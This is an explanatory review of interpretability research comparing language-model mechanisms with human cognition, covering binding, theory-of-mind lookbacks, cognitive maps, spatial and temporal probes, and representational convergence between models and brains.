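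Content works best when the answer comes after the cue. In "Tim loves tea", the residual stream at "tea" can contain "Tim", but the stream at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", because attention only runs backwards. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore relies more on a direct pointer, which it has to obtain in an earlier step. A pointer only works if the text contains the word it points to. When the researchers copied a pointer to "cod" into a text without that word, the model did not answer "cod". It did answer "cod" when they copied the activity from one layer later, which already contained the word itself.

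The researchers combined the three methods in one formula for the score of item i:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = c] + w₃ · [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on position p, and its width, σ, is larger in the middle of the list. The brackets equal 1 for the item that the content (c) or the pointer (r) picks out, and 0 for all others. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the influence of each method. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for Gemma-2-2B, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every item as equally likely (0.50).

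Long stretches of filler text between the groups weakened retrieval by content and further blurred the positions of early items. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could explain why models often overlook information in the middle of a long text.

### How people keep objects apart

People can bind far fewer items at once. In 1997, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel briefly showed people coloured squares and then asked whether one had changed colour. People were almost perfect with up to three squares and got worse as the number grew, which suggests a capacity of about four objects. Psychologists still disagree about whether working memory has a fixed number of slots or spreads a limited amount of precision over everything it holds.

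People also make binding errors. In 2009, Paul Bays and colleagues showed people several coloured squares, then pointed to the place where one had been and asked them to pick its colour on a colour wheel. Some wrong answers matched the colour of another square. In these swap errors, people seem to remember the colour but link it to the wrong place. Swaps are more common when there are more objects and when they are close together.

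The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that people register colours and shapes separately and bind them by attending to a location. When their attention is elsewhere, people who see a red O and a blue X sometimes report a red X. In this theory, location acts as the tag that links a colour to a shape. Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued alongside Jerry Fodor that thought needs symbols, proposed something even closer to a binding identifier. In his theory, vision attaches a few indexes to objects, which distinguish the objects without describing them. People can follow about four identical dots as they move among others, but they often lose track of which is which.

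Models and people may therefore both bind items through a third piece of information, such as order in a text or location in space, and both easily confuse neighbouring items. This similarity is weak evidence of a shared algorithm, as it was for judging the order of passages in a novel. The spread in Gemma's answers also comes from patched runs, not ordinary mistakes. The difference in capacity is clearer, since a person who hears 20 pairs once will forget most of them.

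### Beliefs that differ from the facts

To follow a story about several people, a reader may have to bind each person to different beliefs about the same facts. In a test that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard and goes out. While he is out, his mother moves it to another. Maxi now falsely believes the chocolate is in the first cupboard, so that is the right answer to "Where will Maxi look?"

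A model that ignores beliefs can still answer a false-belief question correctly by choosing the place the story mentioned first, or by repeating the answer to one of the many similar stories in its training text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used 192 passages, taken from a 2023 study, that make these shortcuts less useful. Each passage mentioned both places twice, and which place came first and which came last varied between passages. In half the passages the character saw the object move, so the right answer was its new location.

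On these passages, 613 people were right 82.7% of the time. The 41 open models, none much larger than 32 billion parameters, averaged 56.4%, and the best reached 74.5%. Only 14 of them responded reliably to what the character knew.

Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The size of this effect in people was within the range found across models, so people could have learned it from patterns in language. But people were more sensitive than the models to what John had seen. No model's word probabilities fully accounted for this difference, so it needs some other explanation.

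Some models represent beliefs and facts separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who trained probes on two models with about seven billion parameters. The probes could read both what a character believed and what was true.

### A bottle of beer and a cup of coffee

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses such information. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container.

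Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the researchers' account, the model takes four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink by order. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. At "coffee", it stores the labels "second character" and "second container" as an address, together with the label "second drink".
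3. At the end of the prompt, it forms a pointer from the labels for Carla and the cup. Attention matches this pointer with the address at "coffee" and fetches "second drink".
4. It uses "second drink" as a new pointer, which leads back to the same place and fetches the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model puts one copy of a label, the address, beside the stored information and another copy, the pointer, where the information will be used, so that attention can later match the two. If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer combines "first character" with "second container". No address in the story has that combination, so the right answer is "unknown".

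To test this account, the researchers wrote a second story in which Carla fills the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle. They asked the same question about Carla and copied the model's activity at the last token into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the activity already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied pointer meant "first drink", which is beer in the original story. A simple association between Carla and a drink would not produce this answer.

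The researchers then added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which makes "coffee" the right answer for Bob too. The model seems to label this sentence and look back to it from the question to fetch information about Carla. The evidence again comes from patching, this time by copying activations from a story in which Bob can observe Carla to one in which he can't. Patching the sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question worked after layer 31. In between, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. We would expect this if the model is matching two copies of a label in those layers, because changing only one copy would create a mismatch.

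These stories test whether the model recognises ignorance rather than false belief, since Bob has no belief about the cup. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same steps in an existing set of false-belief stories. But when a story had three characters, none of the three models they tested could reliably take account of who saw whom.

### Old photographs and copied lists

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested smaller models on conflicting beliefs. In one story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. When the researchers changed whom Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about Carol's belief in 99% of cases. They varied the order of the painters so that the model could not succeed by repeating the last colour.

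Other stories stated a belief directly, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models stored both the believed and the real colour in the same part of their activity. A different part, at the end of the question, determined which colour they reported. When the researchers replaced that part with activity from a text about another object in another colour, the models switched between the cup's believed and real colours. They never gave the colour from the other text, so the inserted activity encoded the choice between belief and reality rather than a colour. Removing the part that selects beliefs reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero.

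This mechanism may not be specific to beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared a false belief with two other things that can be out of date: a photograph of a food truck that later moved, and a list in the programming language Python. After the command "b = a.copy()", b keeps its old contents when a changes, much as Alice keeps her old belief if she doesn't see the truck move. After "b = a", both names refer to the same list, so b changes too.

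In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one group of attention heads detected whether a belief, photograph or list was out of date, and a mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. The researchers measured every head's effect in each task. The effects on detecting outdated information correlated at 0.87 between beliefs and code and at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. Steering with the "out of date" signal from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than steering with the signal from belief stories did. The signal from code was about three-quarters as effective. Transfer from beliefs to the other tasks was weaker, so the tasks share only part of their mechanism.

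Sahin and colleagues suggest that this signal selects the old or the current value, which a lookback then fetches. They don't rule out additional circuits for beliefs. Their result is a reason to be cautious about labels such as "belief heads", which *Mechanist* (2026) applies to components of Pythia and OLMo models. Such heads may have a more general function.

### How people follow other people's beliefs

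Three-year-olds usually say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is. A 2001 review of 178 studies by Henry Wellman and colleagues found that children tend to start answering correctly around age four. In some experiments, infants looked longer when someone did not act on a false belief, which suggests that they already expect people to act on such beliefs, but several attempts to replicate these results have failed.

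Small language models can make the same error as three-year-olds. Steele and colleagues found that a model with three billion parameters scored only 28% on questions about what one character thinks another believes, where guessing between the two colours would score 50%. It tended to give the real colour instead of the believed one. But this tendency could have many causes, and the model may simply have learned that most sentences describe how things are.

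Photographs provide a better comparison, because researchers have also used them to test people. Young children struggle with both outdated photographs and false beliefs, which suggests that the two require a shared ability. However, many autistic children answer correctly about photographs but not about beliefs. In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher found that the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Many neuroscientists concluded that people have specialised machinery for thinking about minds. Others have questioned whether the two kinds of story are equally demanding. In 2007, Ian Apperly and colleagues found that brain-injured patients usually performed similarly on the two tasks.

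The brain could run the same algorithm as Qwen in a specialised region, so the existence of such a region would not by itself show that people use a different one. What the region represents is more informative. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflected what another person thought the situation was, but not whether that person was correct. Qwen's detecting heads do almost the reverse, signalling that a belief is out of date without specifying its content.

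Other parts of the brain may provide that signal. In 2021, Mohsen Jamali and colleagues recorded single neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex while patients undergoing brain surgery listened to short stories. Some neurons responded differently to true and false beliefs, and some carried information about what the other person believed. People therefore seem to represent both quantities that the model uses. Nobody has shown that the brain combines them through anything like a lookback. Showing this would require changing one of them and observing the effect on the person's answer.

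### Whether this amounts to theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Tracking who saw what is only one part of it. Prakash and colleagues' prompt included the rule that characters form beliefs only from what they do or observe, so the model did not need to have learned it beforehand. The story about Carol and the painters did not include the rule, so it is better evidence that models connect seeing with believing.

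Theory of mind also includes following beliefs about beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tests of this are easier than they look. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" mentions four layers of belief, but if all four people watched the cake's last move together, the answer is just where it went. In one existing benchmark, only 2.5% of the four-layer questions depended on a different event for each layer.

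You and colleagues wrote new questions that did. Four recent models, answering without special prompting, averaged 73.5% on one-layer questions and 20.0% on four-layer questions. GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. Even when it reasoned in writing, it correctly answered only 42% of the four-layer questions about narrative stories. People correctly answered 6.7% of four-layer questions, but 41.7% of similar questions that allowed a shortcut. GPT-6 Sol benefited less from the shortcuts. The human figures come from a small pilot study with three stories, which participants could not reread, so they don't show that the models are better at this than people. When models were wrong, they often retrieved an event that would have answered a question with fewer layers.

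The models in these experiments have some theory of mind on a narrow definition, because they work out simple beliefs from what characters have seen and use those beliefs to answer. The case for a broader ability is weaker. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Decrypto, a word game in which players have to consider what their teammates and opponents know. Language models did worse than both people and simple programs that only compared the meanings of words.

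## Maps of space and time

A binding links one item to another, such as Carla to her coffee. Some questions need several links at once. If the bakery is north of the school and the library is the same distance east of the bakery, a reader can work out that the school is southwest of the library, although the text never gives that direction.

A cognitive map represents how places relate to one another in a way that supports inference, so a person or animal can use it to find a route they have never taken. A researcher who can decode coordinates from a language model has not shown that it has a cognitive map, because a probe might read the latitudes of Paris and Rome from a model that could never use them to work out which city is further north.

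The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948 after years of experiments with rats. In one, rats learned a roundabout path to food. Tolman and colleagues then blocked that path and opened 18 others in different directions. About a third of the rats chose the one that pointed almost straight at the food. A lamp near the food may have guided them, and attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. In an earlier experiment, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding any food. Once the researchers put food at the end, these rats soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there all along. They had apparently learned the layout while exploring.

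### Place cells, grid cells and time cells

Neuroscientists later found neurons that could make up such a map. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described place cells in the rat hippocampus, a region that also matters for episodic memory. Each place cell fires mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. In 2005, Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many locations, spaced in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), the two kinds of cell are thought to form a cognitive map together.

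Time cells represent moments in a similar way. In 2011, Christopher MacDonald and colleagues recorded neurons in the rat hippocampus during a delay of several seconds. Different neurons fired at different points in the delay, and those that fired later tended to fire for longer.

Brain scans can't pick out single grid cells, but they can detect an indirect sign of them. A hexagonal grid has three axes, 60 degrees apart. If many grid cells line up the same way, their combined activity should rise and fall six times as the direction of movement turns through a full circle:

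signal = baseline + A · cos(6(θ − φ))

Here θ is the direction of movement, φ is the orientation of the grid and A is the strength of the effect. In 2010, Christian Doeller and colleagues found this signal in people moving through a virtual arena. In 2016, Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues found it in people watching drawings of a bird whose neck and legs changed length. In that study, "direction" meant how much the neck changed relative to the legs. People seem to reuse a grid-like code for abstract knowledge, although the signal alone doesn't show that they need the code to reason about the birds.

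### Coordinates in Llama-2

The best-known search for a map inside a language model is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran tens of thousands of headlines and names of places, people and artworks through Llama-2. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the model's activity at the end of each name or headline. The table shows how much of the variation the probes explained for names and headlines they had not seen in training.

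| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 88% | 91% |
| Places in the United States | 80% | 86% |
| Places in New York City | 22% | 36% |
| Death years of historical figures | 79% | 84% |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 79% | 89% |
| Dates of news headlines | 56% | 75% |

More flexible probes did little better. Gurnee and Tegmark worried that the model might represent only which country a place is in, leaving the probe to learn where the countries are. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on places in that country. The predictions got worse but remained much better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. The researchers considered this weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

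The statistics of text could also produce these results. Places in the same region share languages, weather and institutions, so similar words appear around their names. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the worldwide and historical tests with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, without processing the sentence. These vectors explained 50–59% of the variation in coordinates. Spelling is one clue, since the vectors for places further east are closer to those for British forms such as "organising".

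Llama-2-7B did much better, at 88%, but a predictor that simply gave each place the average location for its country would have scored 96%. Within countries, the correlation between Llama's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average location of the missing places. The probes' high scores therefore mostly reflect knowledge of countries, and some finer geography.

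Text statistics may also explain the shape of these representations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that how often two place names or dates appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are. It proves that word vectors trained on such text will arrange months in a circle, years along a curve and places on a curved sheet, and finds similar shapes in larger models. Because the statistics follow real distances, a model could learn a real map from text alone. This finding doesn't show whether the model uses the map.

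### Whether models use these coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark ran a small causal test on Llama-2-7B. They gave it prompts saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19" and fixed the activity of one neuron that tracked release dates. Changing the fixed value changed the decade the model predicted. *More than Correlation* (2023) intervened on spatial representations in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and changed which country the models named for a city.

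*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) studied the positions of objects in a described scene. Steering along the directions for "above", "below" and "left" changed the model's answer every time. Steering towards "behind" worked in only 5% of cases, so the model did not use all of the three-dimensional space the researchers had found.

These experiments show that some spatial and temporal information affects what models write. None of them tested whether a model could find a new route, which Tolman's definition requires.

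### Good directions and impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

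To see what map the turns implied, the researchers drew streets to fit the routes that the random-walk model produced. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another. Occasional mistakes would not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's errors, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to Manhattan.

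They also compared pairs of partial routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. In another test, they forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later looked inside these models in *World Modeling in Transformers*. The first three rows of the table come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues.

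| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Same continuations after two routes to one place (1 = perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid rides with 10% of turns replaced | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Streets a probe can recover | 24% | 12% | 89% |
| Intersections where changing the model's position usually produces the right next move | 15% | 17% | 94% |

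The last row is the most direct evidence of a map. Beckmann and colleagues altered the random-walk model's activity so that it represented the taxi at a different corner, one move from the destination. The model then usually chose the correct move from the new corner. The model also had a "goal compass", a circular representation of the direction to the destination. Setting the compass to north sent the taxi north. Without the compass, the model still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant places.

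A model with such an accurate map can still produce impossible streets if it loses track of its position. The random-walk model represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their representations overlap. Its signal for the current position weakens when a ride is already long but still far from the destination, a situation that was very rare in training. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger than the signal for the correct one, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised the share of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%.

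Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that this model gives unreliable directions, but wrong to infer that its internal map is incoherent. Their conclusion holds up better for the models trained on shortest routes, which developed a compass but only a poor map. The second and third models were the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference, although the third was trained on about three times as many rides.

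Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast using small grids whose locations had new names every time, so a model had to learn each layout from the prompt. When they erased the record of past directions in early layers, a GPT-2 trained on random walks could no longer complete loops of four or more steps. It still completed them perfectly when they erased the record from layer 8 onwards, apparently because it had already worked out its position and no longer needed the route. Models trained to find shortest paths kept relying on the directions throughout.

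Both studies suggest that exploration produces better maps than practice at reaching goals, similar to the result with the rats that wandered without food. However, the models learned only from routes, so the results show that a transformer can learn such maps but not that language models do so from ordinary text.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the end of a line

A language model trained on ordinary text tracks its position within a line very precisely. Much of that text has a fixed line width, so the model has to predict where each line breaks, although its input doesn't include the page layout or the length of each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

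In one example, lines hold up to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", the total would be 46 and the word would fit.

Haiku first counts the characters since the last line break. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate. Ten features then each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features with the place cells of an animal on a narrow track. Time cells may be a closer match, because the ranges widen as the count grows and the model is measuring its distance from an event, the last line break.

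Together the features trace a curve through six dimensions of the residual stream. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts apart, while a separate dimension for each count would waste dimensions.

The curve also helps Haiku notice that a line is nearly full. The model represents the width of earlier lines on a second curve, and an attention head compares the two. In a simplified version with two circles, a count of i is at an angle of 2i degrees and a width of k is at 2k degrees. If the head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees, the match is

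match = cos(2(k − i) − 10)

with the angle in degrees. For a width of 50, the match peaks at a count of 45, five characters before the end. The same rotation works for any width. If both quantities lay on a straight line, multiplying them would give a score that kept rising with the count and had no peak near the boundary.

One such head could not distinguish some distances, such as 5 and 17 characters remaining, so Haiku combines several heads with different rotations. It then compares the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word. These two quantities are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

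The causal evidence is good. Replacing the activity for one count with the average activity for another changed whether Haiku broke the line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only when a line break was due. The researchers also used the mechanism to create an illusion by inserting "@@", which marks a new section in records of changes to code. This drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction, even though it did not make the line longer.

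The curve itself matters more than its idealised shape. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that a simple helix fits the counts in another experiment poorly over a wide range, and that removing the helix affects line breaks mainly on wider lines.

Haiku's mechanism represents position in a way that resembles spatial coding in the brain, but it is better described as a ruler than as a cognitive map because it does not involve choosing between routes.

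### A transformer that resembles the hippocampus

Transformers also have a mathematical link to the hippocampus. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) compares transformers with the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, a model that neuroscientists built to explain place and grid cells.

Suppose an animal sees a cat, moves north and sees a dog, moves east and sees a frog, then moves south and sees a pig. If it now moves west, it should see the cat again, although it has never taken that step. The hippocampal model predicts this by updating a position code g after each move:

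gₜ₊₁ = σ(gₜ · W_a)

Here W_a is a matrix that the model learns for action a, such as "north", and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The model stores each position together with what it saw there. To predict what comes next, it compares its new position with the stored ones. With a few simplifications, such as a single step of retrieval, the two systems recall an observation like this:

hippocampal model: x = α(g · Gᵀ)X

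transformer: x = softmax(g · Gᵀ / √d)X

G contains the earlier positions, X contains the observation at each one, and α is a constant. Both formulas return a mixture of past observations, each weighted by how similar its position is to the current one. The main difference is the softmax, which gives the best match more weight.

To get this correspondence, Whittington and colleagues had to change the transformer. In their version, queries and keys used only position, values used only observations, and the model learned to update its position code from actions. After training on many spatial layouts, some of its position codes resembled grid cells. The units that calculated the softmax resembled place cells, and like many real place cells, they responded to unrelated locations in a new environment.

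The result shows that attention can carry out almost the same memory retrieval that one theory attributes to the hippocampus. It doesn't show that the theory is correct, or that trained language models navigate this way. In those models, queries and keys usually depend on words as well as positions, and the basic position signals don't change with actions. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also limits the comparison to function rather than anatomy. People with severe damage to the hippocampus can still speak and understand language, so a model's resemblance to the hippocampus would not explain how people use language.

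### Maps without coordinates

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) looked for cognitive maps in 11 ordinary language models, using relations such as family trees and age comparisons. Given "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", models with more than about ten billion parameters could work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother. They could also do this with random three-letter names, so they weren't relying on familiar names.

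The researchers then replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with the activity at "Eve" from a text in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The model answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, and did not treat Daisy as Eve's mother. The models had represented the family structure separately from the names, as the hippocampal model represents positions separately from observations.

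But the models mostly stored the relation between each pair of people and combined the pairs when a question required it, rather than placing everyone in one overall coordinate system. This still meets the definition of a cognitive map, because it supports inferences the text never states.

It may also be closer to human navigation than it sounds. In 2017, William Warren and colleagues had people learn a virtual maze with hidden "wormholes" that carried them between places. No consistent flat map could contain the resulting routes, yet people used them when looking for shortcuts. The researchers concluded that people know their surroundings as a network of linked places with rough distances and angles. The grid-like signals in brain scans suggest that people also have a coordinate system, but they may not depend on it to navigate.

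## Whether similar training should produce similar mechanisms

Language models and people both compress large numbers, link properties to the right objects and struggle with some nested sentences. These similarities could be coincidences, or there could be a general reason to expect them. The usual argument for expecting them goes like this:

1. Language models and people face the same task.
2. The task has only a few efficient solutions.
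3. Learning finds those solutions.
4. Models and people therefore end up with similar mechanisms.

Supporters often defend the second premise with the contravariance principle, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's term for the idea that harder goals have fewer solutions. For instance, far fewer kinds of boat can cross an ocean than a pond.

### Testing the premises

Language models and human speakers have overlapping but different tasks. A model first learns to predict text, whereas a speaker starts with something to say and someone to say it to. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models at this stage lack communicative goals, but expect training through feedback and interaction to narrow the gap. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, add that evolution and development shaped the brain, while developers improve models mainly by making them larger and using more data and computing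 power. A larger model may therefore predict people better without its mechanisms becoming more like the brain's.

Addition is a problem for the second premise, because people and models add in several different ways. Supporters could reply that addition is too easy to be a fair test, and that a system that has to do many things at once has fewer ways to do them. The tiny XOR networks described earlier give this reply some support, since they had fewer possible explanations after learning several logical operations together.

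But a solution's efficiency also depends on the system using it. A model could easily store a table of 10,000 sums, but a person would need years to memorise it. Counting up 36 steps is merely tedious for a person but impractical for a model with a fixed number of layers.

Learning also doesn't always find the efficient solution. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. At first the network only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it could also solve new problems, because it had learned to add angles on circles. Networks made this change only when training penalised large connection strengths, a penalty that favours simple solutions.

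Serre and Pavlick give an example of models missing a simple solution. Models trained on simulated orbits predicted new orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks. They had apparently not learned Newton's laws, although those laws generated all of their training data.

### The shared-representation hypothesis

Models might still converge on what they represent, even if they use those representations differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or other data. For example, a photograph and its caption are different records of the same event. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a deeper reality.

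To test this, the researchers gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the matching captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and they did the same for the captions in a language model. They then measured the overlap:

alignment = average of |V(i) ∩ L(i)| / k

Here V(i) and L(i) are the sets of item i's k nearest neighbours in the vision model and the language model, and k is 10. If a beach photograph and its caption have two neighbours in common, their score is 0.2. Choosing neighbours at random would give about 0.01.

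Language models that were better at predicting text were also more closely aligned with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks also represented images more similarly to one another. However, the alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

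They also show how convergence could happen. Some training methods place two things close together if they occur together more often than chance would predict:

similarity(a, b) ≈ log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b near each other. If text and images both recorded every event completely, these probabilities would be the same in each, and so would the similarities. Colours come fairly close to this ideal. Models trained on text arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours, and how often colours appear together in images gives a similar arrangement. Some subjects are further from it, because a caption can't convey everything about a total solar eclipse and a photograph can't easily show a belief in freedom of speech.

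### What the similarity scores measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can seem more alike by chance. Some similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions in a model's activity. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues measured how much similarity remained when images and captions were randomly paired, then corrected for it. On a measure that compares the whole layout of two representations, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed at about 0.85. The models therefore seem to place the same items close together, but not to share an overall layout.

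*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions even this agreement. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. With 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed with each other. A vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. When the number of neighbours compared grew along with the collection, agreement between text and images held steady, so the models do share broad categories.

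Koepke and colleagues also found that when they included recent language models, better ones no longer aligned more closely with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues if the captions contain enough information, although text and image models remain much less alike than two text models or two image models. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) may help explain the disagreement. Some language models represent different captions of the same scene more consistently than others, and correcting for this changes which models seem to align best.

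Two systems could have identical representations and still use them differently. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, for example, had similar number lines but seemed to compare quantities differently.

### Predicting brain activity from language models

If brains share this representation too, then whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out. Researchers usually test for similarity to the brain by recording brain activity while people read or listen to a text, then giving the same text to a model. They predict the activity at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the model's internal activity:

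predicted brain activity = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Each h is one number from the model, and the researchers choose the weights w to fit part of the recording. They then test the predictions on the rest.

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models in this way. GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, did best. In one of three datasets, it predicted all the variation that any model could be expected to predict. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

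Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found a serious flaw in how the study divided its data. Sentences from the same passage could appear in both the data used to fit the weights and the data used to test them. Brain activity changes gradually, so recordings made close together are similar whatever the person is reading. They built a baseline that used only which sentences were close together in time, not their words, and it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better.

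Testing on whole held-out passages reduced the baseline's score to zero. GPT2-XL's score fell too but stayed well above that, so some of its success was real. However, models that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, no longer had a consistent advantage over other designs. Untrained models had also predicted brain activity surprisingly well, but the words' position and the rate at which they appeared fully explained this.

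In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agreed with these criticisms but warned against applying them to the whole field. Many other studies had divided their data properly. A 2022 study also found the link between predicting words and predicting brain activity, using two kinds of recording with about 100 people in each. The three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used had only five or ten people each.

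Newer studies suggest that the scores reflect more than timing. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that models specialised in six kinds of thinking better match the brain systems for their own specialities. Timing can't easily explain this, because all the models received the same text. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that high scores depend on training on human language, though information about word position also matters a great deal.

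Stricter tests have found less evidence that models resemble brains. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required models to beat several controls, such as model activity shifted out of step with the text. None of the 146 comparisons passed, although one set of brain recordings passed a related test when compared with another. Few recordings were suitable for the full analysis, so the result doesn't rule out similarities between models and brains.

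### Why prediction can succeed without a shared algorithm

A prediction can be accurate simply because the model and the brain carry the same information. Suppose a brain region responds more strongly to words for people than to words for objects. A language model also distinguishes these words, so the weighted sum can use that distinction to predict the region's activity. The prediction would work even if the model and the brain combined words into sentences in completely different ways.

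*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. Models predicted brain activity in Mandarin, English and French, with similar patterns across the brain in each language. The patterns barely changed between a model's layers, which is hard to explain if the layers correspond to successive stages of processing in the brain. Surprisal didn't explain which layers predicted best. The models and brains may mainly share information about word meanings.

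*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) challenges the convergence argument more directly. The researchers trained language models to match brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict words. In one test with BERT, the match became significantly worse for six participants, with no significant loss in word prediction. Predicting words therefore doesn't require a model to represent language as the brain does, although the altered models may be worse at other tasks.

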